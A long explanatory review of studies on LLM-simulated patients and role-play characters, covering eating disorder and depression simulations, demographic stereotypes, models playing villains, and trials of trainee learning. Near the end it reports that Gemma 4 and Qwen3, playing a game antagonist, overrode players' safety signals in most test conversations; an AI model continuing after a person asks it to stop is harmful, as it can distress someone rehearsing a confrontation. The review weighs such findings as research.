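*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) found a larger error in the same direction. The researchers took five published case reports of women with eating disorders, each with a known score on the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire. The total score, from 0 to 6, is the average of four subscales covering restraint in eating and concern about eating, body shape and weight. Six models received a case description without the score, wrote a first-person account of eating-related situations and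 filled in the questionnaire in character. For most combinations of model and case, the researchers repeated this 50 times.

The scores were almost frozen. For five of the six models, the standard deviation averaged only 2% to 4% of the mean, and 30% of the questions got exactly the same answer in every run. They were also too high, and the gap tended to grow as the real patient's illness became milder:

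| Case | Real patient's score | Scores from the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Bulimia nervosa | 5.25 | 4.91–5.68 |
| Anorexia nervosa with bingeing and purging | 4.30 | 4.86–5.97 |
| Binge eating with night eating | 3.60 | 4.52–5.76 |
| Binge eating disorder | 3.49 | 3.98–5.39 |
| Purging disorder | 2.64 | 4.08–5.37 |

The excess is clearest in the scores for concern about body shape, which were close to the maximum for everyone and differed by only a third of a point between cases. Scores for restraint differed by almost two points, in keeping with how much each woman restricted her food. The models seem to portray anyone with an eating disorder as hating her body as much as possible. When asked to play a healthy person, the four models tested scored close to zero. They could therefore represent no illness and extreme illness, but not the range between them, which Haase and colleagues call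 the "missing middle".

More detailed prompts didn't fix the mismatch with real patients. The amount of detail, from a bare diagnosis with symptom frequencies to a full life history, explained 1% of the variation in scores. In conversations of nine exchanges, four of the five models' scores rose by 0.08 to 0.22 points, moving further from the real values. The clinical psychologist on the team still found the accounts realistic, so an expert judging by impression would have passed these patients.

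Nobody gave the same case reports to actors or clinicians, who might also have overplayed them. The researchers had three models score the accounts without seeing the prompts, and the totals were similarly high. This is limited confirmation, because the scoring models may share the stereotype of the models that wrote the accounts.

The depression study avoids this problem because it used human raters. Its simulated patients were off by about half a point per symptom, compared with 0.7 to 1.8 points here, on scales that both run from 0 to 6. One likely reason is that its prompt included a target score and a matching description for each symptom. Specifying each symptom's severity probably helps more than adding biography, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

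### How simulated depression differs from real speech

Both studies test whether one patient matches one profile. PSI-Bench, a benchmark built by Hoang and colleagues, compares groups of simulated patients with groups of real people. The researchers used 1,398 conversations about depression from public collections, in which people talked to a therapist or a supporter. Each conversation came with a profile of the person seeking help. The researchers gave these profiles to simulated patients and had another model play the therapist for up to 16 turns.

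They combined seven models with two simulator designs, which made 14 simulators. One design was Patient-Ψ, with its cognitive case model. The other was Roleplay-doh, which turns experts' feedback into written rules and checks each reply against them. The benchmark works at three levels:

- **Turn:** the number of words per message and per sentence, and the main emotion in each message.
- **Dialogue:** how varied the patient's vocabulary is, how often words linked to depression appear (such as "always" and "never", words for low mood, and hesitations), and whether the patient is stuck in the problem, beginning to reflect on it or changing.
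- **Population:** how the shares of patients in each stage and emotion shift from turn to turn, and how much vocabulary varies between patients.

Each measure becomes a similarity score out of 100. For length, the formula is

similarity = 100 × exp(−|ln(simulated average ÷ real average)|)

which works out to the smaller average as a percentage of the larger one. If real messages average 18 words and simulated ones 64, the similarity is 28. For stages and emotions, the benchmark computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence at each turn, a measure that is zero when two groups divide among the categories in the same proportions. It averages the divergence over 16 turns and subtracts it from 100.

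| | Real people | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 15 to 28 |
| Stuck in the problem | Over 40% throughout the first 16 turns | Most move on by about turn 3 |
| Messages with no clear emotion | 25–50% at any turn | Almost none after the opening |
| Course of emotions | Negative feelings fade slowly; positive ones rise a little, then fall | Fear and sadness give way to positive feelings by about turn 5 |
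| Vocabulary | Less varied, and very different from person to person | More varied, and much the same in every patient |
| Words linked to depression | In fewer messages, but closely packed | In more messages, but thinly spread |

When asked about her week, a real patient might type "Same. Didn't go out much," while a simulated patient might write a paragraph linking her poor sleep to a fear of disappointing her mother, and add that it helps to talk about it.

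Patient-Ψ running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored highest, at 62.5 out of 100, and Roleplay-doh running on gpt-oss-120b scored lowest, at 34.0. In both designs, gpt-oss-120b did worse than the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. Hoang and colleagues suspect that larger models write patients who are too coherent and understand themselves too well.

They also conclude that the simulator's design matters more than the choice of model. Their scores support the claim that design matters more than model size, but not that it matters more than the choice of model in general. Switching from one design to the other with the same model changed the score by 8 to 9 points on average. Switching between two random models would change it by about 7 points in Patient-Ψ and 10 in Roleplay-doh.

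To check the benchmark's ranking, 20 mental health experts compared pairs of conversations from simulators at least four places apart. The majority agreed with the ranking 92% of the time. This is good evidence that the ranking reflects realism, though pairs that far apart are easier to judge, and individual experts agreed with one another only moderately. The result also doesn't show that the top simulator closely resembles a real patient. The experts described the less realistic patients as too polished and too quick to propose coping strategies.

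Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself. The real people talked to humans, while the simulated patients talked to a model, and a wordy, encouraging AI therapist could prompt long replies and early recoveries. The real data also isn't a sample of psychiatric patients in treatment. AnnoMI, one of its sources, consists of transcribed demonstrations of motivational interviewing, and some of the clients may have been acting. These differences are still unlikely to fully explain why the simulated patients' messages were at least three times as long as real ones.

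### Patients who are too alike

The uniform vocabulary in PSI-Bench is one sign that simulated people vary less than real ones. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) had models answer a questionnaire on distrust of the health care system as if they were particular people. The models reproduced the main differences by age and gender, but their answers clustered together and avoided the extremes. In the eating disorder study, the answers clustered at an extreme instead.

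The flattening may also be worse for some groups. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) asked five models to describe themselves as people of different backgrounds. Descriptions of Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were more alike than those of other groups, and used more words that marked the person's background.

If a teacher leaves the demographics to the model, the mix of patients can also be unrepresentative. *Towards representative GenAI in health professions education* compared simulated patients and clinical images with census and survey data. Men, middle-aged adults and lighter skin tones appeared too often, and certain ethnic and age groups were almost absent. In *Combating gender bias in generative large language models*, the gender mix of GPT-4's practice patients differed significantly from the expected one in most of the scenarios tested. These were older models, and a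 teacher can specify each patient's age, sex and ethnicity, but the model still has to fill in what such a person is like.

The medRxiv preprint *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, September 2026) tested models on a case about whether a patient needs preventive medication for HIV. It varied six demographic characteristics in 216 combinations and ran 4,320 conversations with fixed questions. Anal sex, which carries a relatively high risk of HIV transmission, appeared in every gay man's case, 83% of bisexual men's and 3% of heterosexual men's. Together, the six characteristics explained 32% of the variation in the simulated patients' sexual risk.

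Part of that pattern is real, since sexual orientation does predict sexual behavior. Yesil reports that the model exaggerated it but gives no figures for actual men, so the size of the exaggeration is unclear. With almost no exceptions in the simulator, a trainee could skip the question whenever the man was heterosexual and almost never miss anything.

The audit also checked for bias separately in the case scripts the model wrote and in the patient's answers it then improvised in conversation. The model wrote women as heavier drinkers than men in the scripts, then played them as lighter drinkers, so the two errors canceled out in the finished conversations. Somebody who checked only those conversations would have missed both errors. A school that wrote its own scripts would be left with just the error from the role-play.

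Cook and colleagues found no bias in any of their 60 conversations, which doesn't contradict this. A gay man at risk of HIV is a plausible patient, so the stereotype becomes visible only when an auditor compares many patients and sees how rarely a gay man is at low risk or a heterosexual man at high risk.

### Is a simulator good enough if it teaches?

A teacher could reply that these differences don't matter much, because training tools don't have to look real. A CPR manikin doesn't look like a dying man, but people can learn compressions on it because its chest resists like a real one. By that standard, a simulated patient has to be realistic only in what the trainee is practicing. A trainee learning to ask plainly about suicide may lose little if the patient's sentences are too long.

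A school can't judge a simulated patient by asking students whether they liked it. *Medical Interview Performance Using an AI-Based Standardized Patient* (Yanagita and Uehara, 2026) reports a trial in which 48 medical students in Japan interviewed both a text-based GPT-4o patient and a physician playing the same part, in a depression case and an appendicitis case. The students were about equally satisfied with both, at 6.0 and 5.9 out of 7, and felt more actively engaged in taking the history with the AI. Two specialists nevertheless gave them lower marks for their interviews with the AI, 22.7 against 23.9, which the students' satisfaction ratings did not reflect. The difference in marks is small and may come from typing to a patient without a face or a voice. The trial did not measure what the students learned.

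Simulated patients are most likely to teach the wrong lesson through unrealistic responses to the trainee, because she will read those responses as feedback. If a simulated depressed client starts to reflect by the third turn no matter what she says, she may credit her own technique. When a real client is still stuck at turn 16, she may then decide that she is failing and start giving advice. A simulated patient who doesn't mind jargon or clumsy questions gives her no reason to drop them. Developers have mostly not checked for this. *EmoPatient* (2026), which describes a simulator for palliative care conversations, reviewed the literature and found that earlier systems rarely treated changes in a patient's emotions as a main goal of design or evaluation.

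A trainee who practices only on simulated patients who name every feeling gets no practice drawing out feelings that a patient hasn't put into words. Between a quarter and half of the real people in PSI-Bench expressed no clear emotion at any given turn, so trainees need to learn how to respond to answers like "fine" and "not much". Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues (2026), in *Patients With Personality*, try to correct this by having patients answer only what the clinician asks and by letting the teacher adjust their personality. Their patient with chest pain begins with "My chest hurts!" instead of a full medical history.

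Exaggerated severity does little harm when a trainee is learning to stay calm with a very ill patient, but it can mislead her when she is learning to recognize or measure illness. A student whose simulated eating disorder patients all loathe their bodies could miss a real patient who purges but worries less about her shape. The answer key can make things worse for someone learning to score depression. After each interview in the MADRS study, raters saw a chart comparing their scores with the patient's preset profile. Suppose the preset score is 14, but the model portrays a patient who would score 20, and a trainee correctly gives that score. The chart will show her score as six points too high. After enough such corrections, she may start scoring real patients as less depressed than they are.

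## Why do safety-trained models play abusers and villains badly?

Simulated patients tend to be too open and too articulate. When a model plays someone who means harm, the character is usually not malicious enough, or is too obviously malicious. Most of the evidence comes from fictional characters, because researchers can sort them by how wicked they are and have the same models play all of them.

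### From paragons to villains

*Too Good to be Bad* took its characters from scenes in novels. A language model labeled each character's traits and placed the character on one of four moral levels. Villains made up less than 3% of the full collection, so the paper used a test set with 200 characters at each level. It tested 18 models from 2025, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately.

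| Level | Kind of character | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good people | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put themselves first but don't necessarily wish anyone harm | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, such as the sadistic boy king Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Each model got a profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A second model then listed everything the character said or did that didn't fit the profile, and gave each slip a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

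score = 5 − 0.5 × *D* − 0.1 × *M* + 0.15 × *T*

where *D* is the total severity of the slips, *M* is the severity of the worst one and *T* is the number of times the character spoke. The last term makes up for the fact that longer dialogues leave more room for slips. A character who spoke ten times and slipped twice, with severities of 2 and 3, would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.5 = 3.7.

Nearly three quarters of the decline in scores occurs between flawed but good characters and egoists. Models apparently struggle mainly with selfishness, and adding malice makes a role only slightly harder. This is a problem for training simulators because a controlling husband or a con artist may have more in common with an egoist than with a villain like Joffrey. Reasoning before replying didn't help. In models that can reply with or without reasoning, the villain score was 2.57 with it and 2.59 without it.

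The researchers conclude that models fail at exactly the traits that safety training discourages. Their list of the worst-played villain traits begins with hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, with average penalties of 3.55, 3.54 and 3.52. But the other figures fit this explanation only loosely. Manipulative villains had a penalty of 3.39, hardly worse than cruel ones at 3.33. The 23 loyal villains had 3.74, and even loyal paragons had 3.43, though presumably no developer trains a model to avoid loyalty. Each character also has several traits, so it's hard to tell which one caused a penalty.

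The evidence that models replace manipulation with aggression comes from reading their output. In one scene, the fairy queen Maeve wants to get into a rival king's tower. In the original story, she tries to seduce him. In Claude Opus 4.1's version, she called him an "arrogant fool", he threatened her, and she gave away the location of a valuable key for almost nothing. GLM-4.6 wrote a wary exchange of smiles and hints and lost half as many points. Some characters' scores fit the same pattern. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive brawler in *Trainspotting*, had a penalty of only 1.29, while Kate, the cold manipulator in *East of Eden*, had 3.70. These are only a few examples, though, and Begbie's profile also lists him as manipulative.

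Teachers can't rely on a chatbot's general ranking to find one that plays villains well. GLM-4.6 came first at playing villains but tenth on Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between chatbots' answers. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first on Arena but came 14th at playing villains. Across all 18 models, the correlation between the two scores works out at about 0.04, or practically zero.

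The researchers interpret the Claude models' low rankings as a sign that strong safety training makes models worse at playing villains. But they had no measure of how much safety training each model had received, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked lowest.

### Is immorality really the problem?

Models might play villains badly for simpler reasons, such as heroes being more famous or the way a profile is written. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, tested these possibilities separately with 211 characters whose profiles all covered the same 28 points. About half came from well-known films and series, and the researchers had models invent the rest. About half of each group were immoral. Every profile was written both as a structured form and in ordinary prose. Five openly available models then played the characters in interviews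 and three-character scenes.

In the interviews, scored on a 5-point scale, immoral characters scored 0.20 to 0.35 lower than moral ones in every model. Neither fame nor format changed a model's average by more than 0.07. In the scenes, mostly moral casts scored between 25 and 45, and mostly immoral casts scored 6 to 9 points lower. A language model did the scoring, but human raters found the same trend.

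The researchers also reversed characters' morality while keeping their personal details. In two models, turning good characters bad lowered scene scores by 20 to 22 points, while turning bad characters good raised them by only 2 to 3. Both changes go in the expected direction, but the difference in size suggests that rewriting itself lowers scores, perhaps by making the profile less coherent. That would exaggerate the drop and hide part of the gain.

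Scores fell most when a character's goals and moral beliefs were immoral, and least when the immorality was in personality traits such as extraversion. A model might therefore imitate a con artist's easy manner but fail to pursue his goals.

To find out where the weakness comes from, Jun and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo 3.1, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. One had only supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. The other also had preference training, which makes a model more likely to give replies that people prefer. The gap between moral and immoral casts was 4.5 points after supervised training and 7.6 after preference training.

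About 60% of the gap therefore existed before preference training began. But the overall score combines several qualities. On the part that measures how closely a performance follows the profile, the gap grew from 2.4 to 9.7, because the score for immoral casts fell by nearly half while the score for moral casts rose slightly. Preference training probably causes much of the trouble models have in sticking to an immoral profile, at least in this model family. It can't be the whole explanation, and Jun and colleagues point out that scenes of conflict and manipulation may be harder to write. They narrowed the gap in two models by changing how the models choose their words, without retraining them.

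### Describing a trait and showing it

A personality questionnaire is a poor test of whether a model can play a disagreeable character, because the model can give the right answers in character and then write in a way that doesn't fit the character.

In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) gave four models a trait to portray and compared their questionnaire answers with their free text. The questionnaire results were mixed, but some models clearly separated high from low agreeableness or neuroticism. In free text, nearly half of the passages meant to express a level of neuroticism showed no detectable sign of the trait, and most models sounded calm even when prompted for high neuroticism. Several also sounded agreeable when prompted for low agreeableness. These models are now old, and the language model that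 judged the texts was least reliable on neuroticism.

Other studies found a similar gap between what a model reports about itself and what it does. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, told models to be agreeable. The models' scores on agreeableness questionnaires rose sharply, but they became no more likely to change their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, suggest that this is partly because the questions make it obvious which trait they measure. When the researchers reworded the questions to hide the trait, the models' answers became less consistent. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, later tested 11 models and found the same problem. Persona prompts made the models' self-descriptions more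 consistent across conversations but did not make their behavior match those descriptions.

Safety training can't fully explain this split, because it also appears with morally neutral traits. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models played people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Characters with severe symptoms averaged 29 out of 36 on a self-report scale, but only 20 when other models rated their writing. In longer conversations, the writing ratings fell by 3.5 points between turns 6 and 18, while the self-reports barely changed.

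This may be partly because a questionnaire covers every symptom, while a conversation gives a character few chances to show them. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) found little of this fading when the conversation followed a script with prompts relevant to the task. Someone building a simulated manipulator could similarly write scenes in which the character has something to gain.

Difficult traits also seem to come through in free text. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neuroticism showed clearly in dialogue when the prompt asked for it. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), Claude agents told to be disagreeable worked together on a coding project. One called another an "insufferable know-it-all", but the team still completed about as much work as usual. The agents were hostile in tone but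 did not obstruct the work, whereas a human colleague could sabotage a project while staying polite.

### Learning to watch for the wrong signs

Suppose a woman uses a chatbot to practice refusing to give her partner the passcode to her phone. A controlling partner might remind her that she has his, look hurt, drop the subject and bring it up again when she is tired. If the model has him shout and threaten to leave instead, she practices standing up to a threat, but she may also come to believe that a man who never raises his voice can't be controlling her.

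This risk is an inference from tests on fictional characters. None of these studies had a model play an abuser for a trainee and then checked what the trainee noticed in real people. Trials of practice with simulated manipulators are a separate body of evidence. Real abusers also shout, and a police officer practicing de-escalation needs a character who does. The problem matters most when trainees are learning to recognize manipulation.

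Writing the tactics into the character's profile may not be enough to fix the problem. Maeve's profile described her as a master of manipulation who uses charm and deception, but in Claude's version she still resorted to insults.

### Have newer models improved?

The leading models of 2026 appear to have no published results on the villain benchmark. Jun and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, which had the largest gap of the five models in the multi-character scenes.

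*RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some newer models are less likely than their predecessors to act on a character's values. It tested 17 models on dilemmas in which a role's values conflicted with conventional ethics, and 12 chose the conventional option more often than not. GPT-4.1 followed the role's values 59% of the time and the later GPT-5.1 only 25%, while DeepSeek's models fell from 51% in V3 to 23% in V3.2. But most of the roles were ordinary jobs and hobbies, so the conventional choice may sometimes be realistic. A real trade compliance officer, for example, might also report a violation that would delay a shipment.

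*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on a model from 2026. The researchers had three models play the antagonist in a game, with instructions to stay menacing and in character but respect a player's safety signals. They tested the models with simulated players designed to provoke failures. Gemma 4, the 2026 model, overrode the safety signals in 62% of conversations, and the older Qwen3 did so in 58%. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly failed in the opposite way, breaking character in 73%. Ordinary players would probably see fewer failures. The results show that Gemma 4 often keeps playing when it should stop, but not whether it can play a subtle manipulator.

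### A defect or a barrier?

*Too Good to be Bad* treats the weakness as a defect. It calls for safety training that distinguishes portraying a villain in a story from producing content that would do real harm, because fiction, education and social science all need convincing portrayals of bad people.

The weakness could also protect people, because a model that writes manipulative messages badly is less useful to a con artist. A message that pressures a trainee in an exercise would put the same pressure on a real victim if someone sent it to them.

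This weakness is a poor safeguard against misuse, though. It hinders the teacher as much as the con artist, and either can switch to a model that plays villains better. Models with this weakness still produce insults and threats, which could upset someone practicing alone. A model that fails to make Maeve seductive might also still write a good scam email, but none of these studies tested that.

A better reason to be careful about fixing it is that fine-tuning a model for role-play can weaken its safety, according to earlier work cited in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026). The game test suggests another, which is that a model can get better at staying in character without getting better at stopping when it should. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to break character when players stepped outside the game, which a trainer might not mind. If someone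 is rehearsing a confrontation with an abusive partner, a simulator that breaks character too early is a nuisance, but one that continues after she asks it to stop could harm her. A good simulator has to stay menacing but stop when asked, and none of the three models did both reliably.

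## Do therapists and counselors learn from simulated patients?

The direct way to judge a simulated patient is to test what trainees can do after using it, since realism is neither necessary nor sufficient for teaching a useful skill. But according to *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment*, researchers still evaluate many virtual patients mainly on usability, satisfaction or perceived realism.

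Trainees' enjoyment of the practice is the weakest evidence that they learned from it. Increased confidence is slightly better evidence, and good performance with another simulated patient or an actor is much better. The most important outcome is how trainees treat real clients, which no trial of a language-model patient appears to have measured. The closest substitute is a study of police officers who practiced on computer-simulated children and then interviewed real children.

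### Liking the practice

Trainees mostly like practicing with simulated patients. In *Scaffolding Empathy*, Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore (2025) built a simulated patient with an alcohol problem for counselors learning motivational interviewing. After a session, counselors can review what they said and how it changed the patient's simulated state of mind, such as his confidence in resisting cravings. Professional and student counselors found the system easy to use and were satisfied with it. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) notes that users of Patient-Ψ also felt it improved their knowledge and confidence more than traditional methods did.

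Akkurt, Maurya and Brown (2025), in *Learning Through Simulation*, asked counseling students to spend 30 to 40 minutes with ChatGPT playing Omar, an anxious 22-year-old who doubts that he belongs in college. They invited 212 students, received nine transcripts and held a group interview with four of the nine. The four valued practicing at home without an audience, and one said that over-preparing this way calmed their nerves. But another called Omar "the world's most pleasant client", and one had solved all his problems "in just a few prompts".

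The trainees may therefore have liked Omar partly because he was agreeable, which also made him a poor patient to practice on. One trainee felt validated when Omar seemed to reach an insight, but on reflection attributed the insight to the model's agreeableness.

### Feeling more confident

*Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals* (Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulator for suicide safety planning. A safety plan lists a patient's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to keep the means of suicide out of reach. Twenty nurses and nursing assistants from psychiatric units in Montpellier spent about 20 minutes writing one with "Sophie", a 30-year-old patient played by the model who had recently been hospitalized after an aborted suicide attempt. The model then gave feedback in the role of a psychologist.

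The staff scored the exercise 31.9 out of 40 for acceptability, a total covering its usefulness, how much they felt they had learned, whether they would recommend it and the quality of the feedback. Their willingness to take on an actively suicidal patient rose from 6.65 to 7.75 out of 10 (*p* = 0.03). This was one of five ratings they gave before and after the session, so a single rise of this size could be due to chance. There was no comparison group, and 17 of the 20 staff had already trained in safety planning. Nobile and colleagues set out only to learn whether staff would accept the tool, which they apparently would, and did not check whether their safety plans improved.

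In a randomized trial at the University of Foggia, Merla (2026) assigned 56 master's students in diagnostic technical health professions to a 20-hour communication course. Half practiced with ChatGPT's voice mode playing a patient, and the other half did role-plays with human facilitators. A week later, the ChatGPT group rated their own communication skills much higher than the role-play group did. Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of the scores, was 1.18, and researchers usually call 0.8 large.

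That is a surprisingly large advantage over practice with people. Merla measured confidence only after the course, so there is no way to check that the groups started out equal, although chance would rarely produce such a gap between randomly assigned groups. The bigger problem is that nobody observed the students communicating. Those who practiced with the machine also felt just as apprehensive about communicating as the role-play group did. The students were not trainee therapists, and a student who has only practiced with a machine that is patient with her may overestimate how well she would do with a person.

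In *The effect of AI-enabled virtual patient simulation on training outcomes and insecurities*, Cecil, Kokje and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 87 psychology students and psychotherapy trainees to one of two activities over four days. One group spoke with four AI patients, each simulating depression, panic disorder, generalized anxiety or an adjustment disorder, and received automatic feedback. The other group watched four role-played therapy sessions on YouTube.

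Both the group that practiced with AI patients and the group that watched videos felt more competent afterward. Self-efficacy rose by 0.37 points on a 10-point scale in the AI group and by 0.56 in the video group. Insecurity fell by 0.68 points on a 7-point scale in the AI group and by 1.13 in the video group. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect differences below about 0.6 standard deviations, so either method could have a modest advantage. If watching someone else do therapy raises confidence as much as doing it, a rise in confidence after simulated practice is weak evidence that the practice taught anything.

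### Practice with and without feedback

Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, measured what trainees actually did. They recruited 94 novices in the US and UK through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. Most had studied psychology or social work, and all had less than a year of counseling experience. After a five-minute tutorial, each of them chatted by text with three simulated patients:

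1. For ten minutes, as a first test, they talked to a man who felt abandoned after the holidays.
2. For twenty minutes, as practice, they talked to a veteran who was in therapy on a court's orders and wanted to see his children again.
3. For ten minutes, as a final test, they talked to a young adult with low mood and family problems.

GPT-4o played all three patients, following rules that experienced counselors had helped write. For example, the patients were skeptical of advice and not very good at recognizing their own problems.

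Louie and colleagues' system also let a randomly chosen half of the novices get feedback on each message they sent during the practice conversation. The other half practiced without feedback. The feedback came from a second model, fine-tuned on experts' comments on counseling transcripts. It pointed out strengths and weaknesses, explained what the message should have aimed for and offered an alternative.

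To score the tests, the researchers trained classifiers, small models that label text, to recognize good and bad uses of each skill. A novice's score for empathy was

score = messages with strong empathy ÷ all messages sent

so someone who sent ten messages, three of them strongly empathic, scored 30%. For suggestions, the classifier counted the inappropriate ones, and a lower score was better. The table shows how scores changed between the first and final tests, in percentage points, with Cohen's *d* in parentheses.

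| Skill | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | −9.6 (−0.52) | +5.4 (0.23) | 15.0 (0.72) |
| Reflections (restating what the client has expressed) | +1.4 (0.18) | +3.7 (0.32) | 2.3 (0.20) |
| Questions | +2.4 (0.12) | +6.6 (0.36) | 4.1 (0.22) |
| Inappropriate suggestions | −5.9 (−0.39) | −5.5 (−0.28) | 0.4 (0.02) |

Louie and colleagues conclude that practice with feedback improved reflections and questions, while practice alone did not and made empathy worse. The evidence that practice with feedback improved these skills is weak. The gains in reflections and questions had *p*-values of 0.034 and 0.018. When the researchers test changes in confidence, they correct for 21 comparisons, and *p*-values of 0.021 and 0.026 don't count as significant. Under the same correction, neither gain would be significant. The group with feedback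 also didn't improve significantly more on either skill than the group without it.

The result for empathy is much stronger. The difference between the groups was large (*p* = 0.001), and because the novices were randomly assigned to get feedback or not, the feedback very probably caused it. Novices who had seen more alternatives with strong empathy also showed more empathy in the final test, which fits that explanation.

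It is less clear that practice alone made anyone less empathic. Everyone met the patients in the same order, and the last patient was less emotionally forthcoming than the first, so the change of patient may explain some of the drop. The study had no group that took both tests without practicing in between, which would have settled this.

The scoring may also favor the feedback group. The classifiers were trained mainly on the same expert comments as the feedback model, so the test rewarded the style of reply that the feedback taught. That seems acceptable if the experts were right about good counseling, but a human supervisor with other priorities might have seen a smaller difference.

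The novices' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. Those who practiced without feedback became more confident in listening, asking open questions and reflecting feelings (*d* = 0.44) while their empathy scores dropped, so measuring only confidence would have made this kind of practice look successful. They underrated themselves on these skills by about 12 percentile points before the practice and overrated themselves by about 6 afterward. Among those who got feedback, confidence in these skills barely changed.

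### How practice can teach bad habits

The most likely explanation is that the novices learned from how the patients reacted. The patients' rules made them resist advice, so novices in both groups offered less of it, but no rule made the patients respond warmly to empathy.

A trainee might tell the simulated veteran that missing his children's birthdays must be awful, and get a short, gloomy reply. When she asks what the court order says, he gives her several facts. After twenty minutes of this, she has good reason to think that questions get clients to talk more than sympathy does. Sympathy might have led a real client to say more, but she has no way to learn that from the exercise.

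The trainees' own accounts of the final test suggest something similar. In the group without feedback, 48% said they had used suggestions successfully, compared with 14% in the group with feedback. Many trainees without feedback still saw their job as finding a solution, and had only learned to gather more information before proposing one. Some kept rewording the same solution to try to persuade the client.

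A simulated patient's fixed rules can even penalize trainees for doing the right thing. *Validating GenAI feedback in suicide prevention training* (Haber, Levi-Belz and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator for Question, Persuade, Refer, a short course that teaches people to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to get help and refer them to a service. The simulated colleague, Ido, could not reveal suicidal thoughts before the tenth turn or agree to seek help before the twentieth. If a trainee asked him directly about suicide at turn five, as the course teaches, he could not answer truthfully.

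Simulators such as PatientAct, whose client becomes more trusting when the therapist does well, should reduce this problem, though trainees may still need feedback. Louie and colleagues think that a responsive patient can discourage a bad approach, but that trainees need to see a better one before they can adopt it. Their trial is consistent with this, although it did not include a patient who responded to empathy.

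### Can a model give good feedback?

If much of the benefit comes from feedback, anyone who has a model give that feedback needs to know how good the model's judgment is. In Haber and colleagues' study, the model that had played Ido then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 in the role of a psychologist. Three people with backgrounds in psychology and training in the course scored the same 54 conversations.

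The model's scores correlated at 0.72 with the average of the three raters' scores, so it was fairly good at distinguishing stronger conversations from weaker ones. But its scores were 1.2 points higher than the raters' on average. On the model's scale, 5 or 6 means inconsistent skills and 7 or 8 means solid ones, so the inflated scores could lead someone with inconsistent suicide prevention skills to think she has mastered them. Part of the gap may come from the instructions. The raters judged how closely a conversation followed the course, whereas the model used a longer list of criteria that included building trust. A school could subtract a point from every score, but it would still have to check that the correction worked for its own students.

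The feedback in Louie and colleagues' trial erred in the other direction. One participant received criticism on six of seven messages and concluded that "nothing's ever going to be right for this AI". Others found comments that contradicted earlier ones or overlooked what the patient had already told them. A participant who had worked with addiction objected that the model kept recommending empathy when the safety of the veteran's children should have come first. This participant would have called child protection services, but a novice without that experience might have followed the model's advice. Most participants still found the feedback helpful.

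How trainees use the feedback also matters. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 doctoral students who used a voice version of the same tool during the last five weeks of a ten-week course. After every session, the software randomly chose one of four ways for the student to review it: with or without AI feedback, and with questions about either the whole session or particular replies. Most students did at least six sessions and so tried several options, which gives a small class more statistical power than splitting it into four groups would.

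Students found feedback most useful when they had to compare their reply with the model's alternative and then write a new one. They rated this 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for reviewing the whole session without feedback. In most of the 17 cases, they combined the two replies or kept their own. They copied the model's version in only 5, which is encouraging for teachers who worry about students deferring to the software.

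Students liked this kind of review best, but it didn't measurably improve their next session, in which they used strong questions less. The researchers suggest that the students were trying approaches the classifiers didn't measure. This is plausible, since the course was about the relationship between therapist and client and the classifiers covered only basic skills. The drop could also be a chance result among several comparisons, and a software fault had disrupted the baseline condition.

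### From a simulated patient to an actor

A trainee who gets better at talking to chatbots may only have learned how chatbots behave. Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, therefore tested people with human actors before and after training. Their simulator, SOPHIE, is a talking avatar of a 60-year-old woman with incurable lung cancer. It combines GPT-3.5 with scripted response templates that keep the conversation on topic.

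The 51 participants were students and practicing clinicians, mostly in medicine and nursing. All watched a video about three skills: responding to emotion, being clear about the prognosis, and finding out what the patient wants. Half then spent 30 minutes practicing the skills with SOPHIE and receiving feedback, while the other half spent the same time reading about them. Each participant had a video call with an actor before and after the training. The actor and four other raters scored every call without knowing which training the participant had received, and the four other raters also didn't know which call came first.

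| Average score, from 0 to 1 | SOPHIE, before | SOPHIE, after | Reading, before | Reading, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to emotion | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
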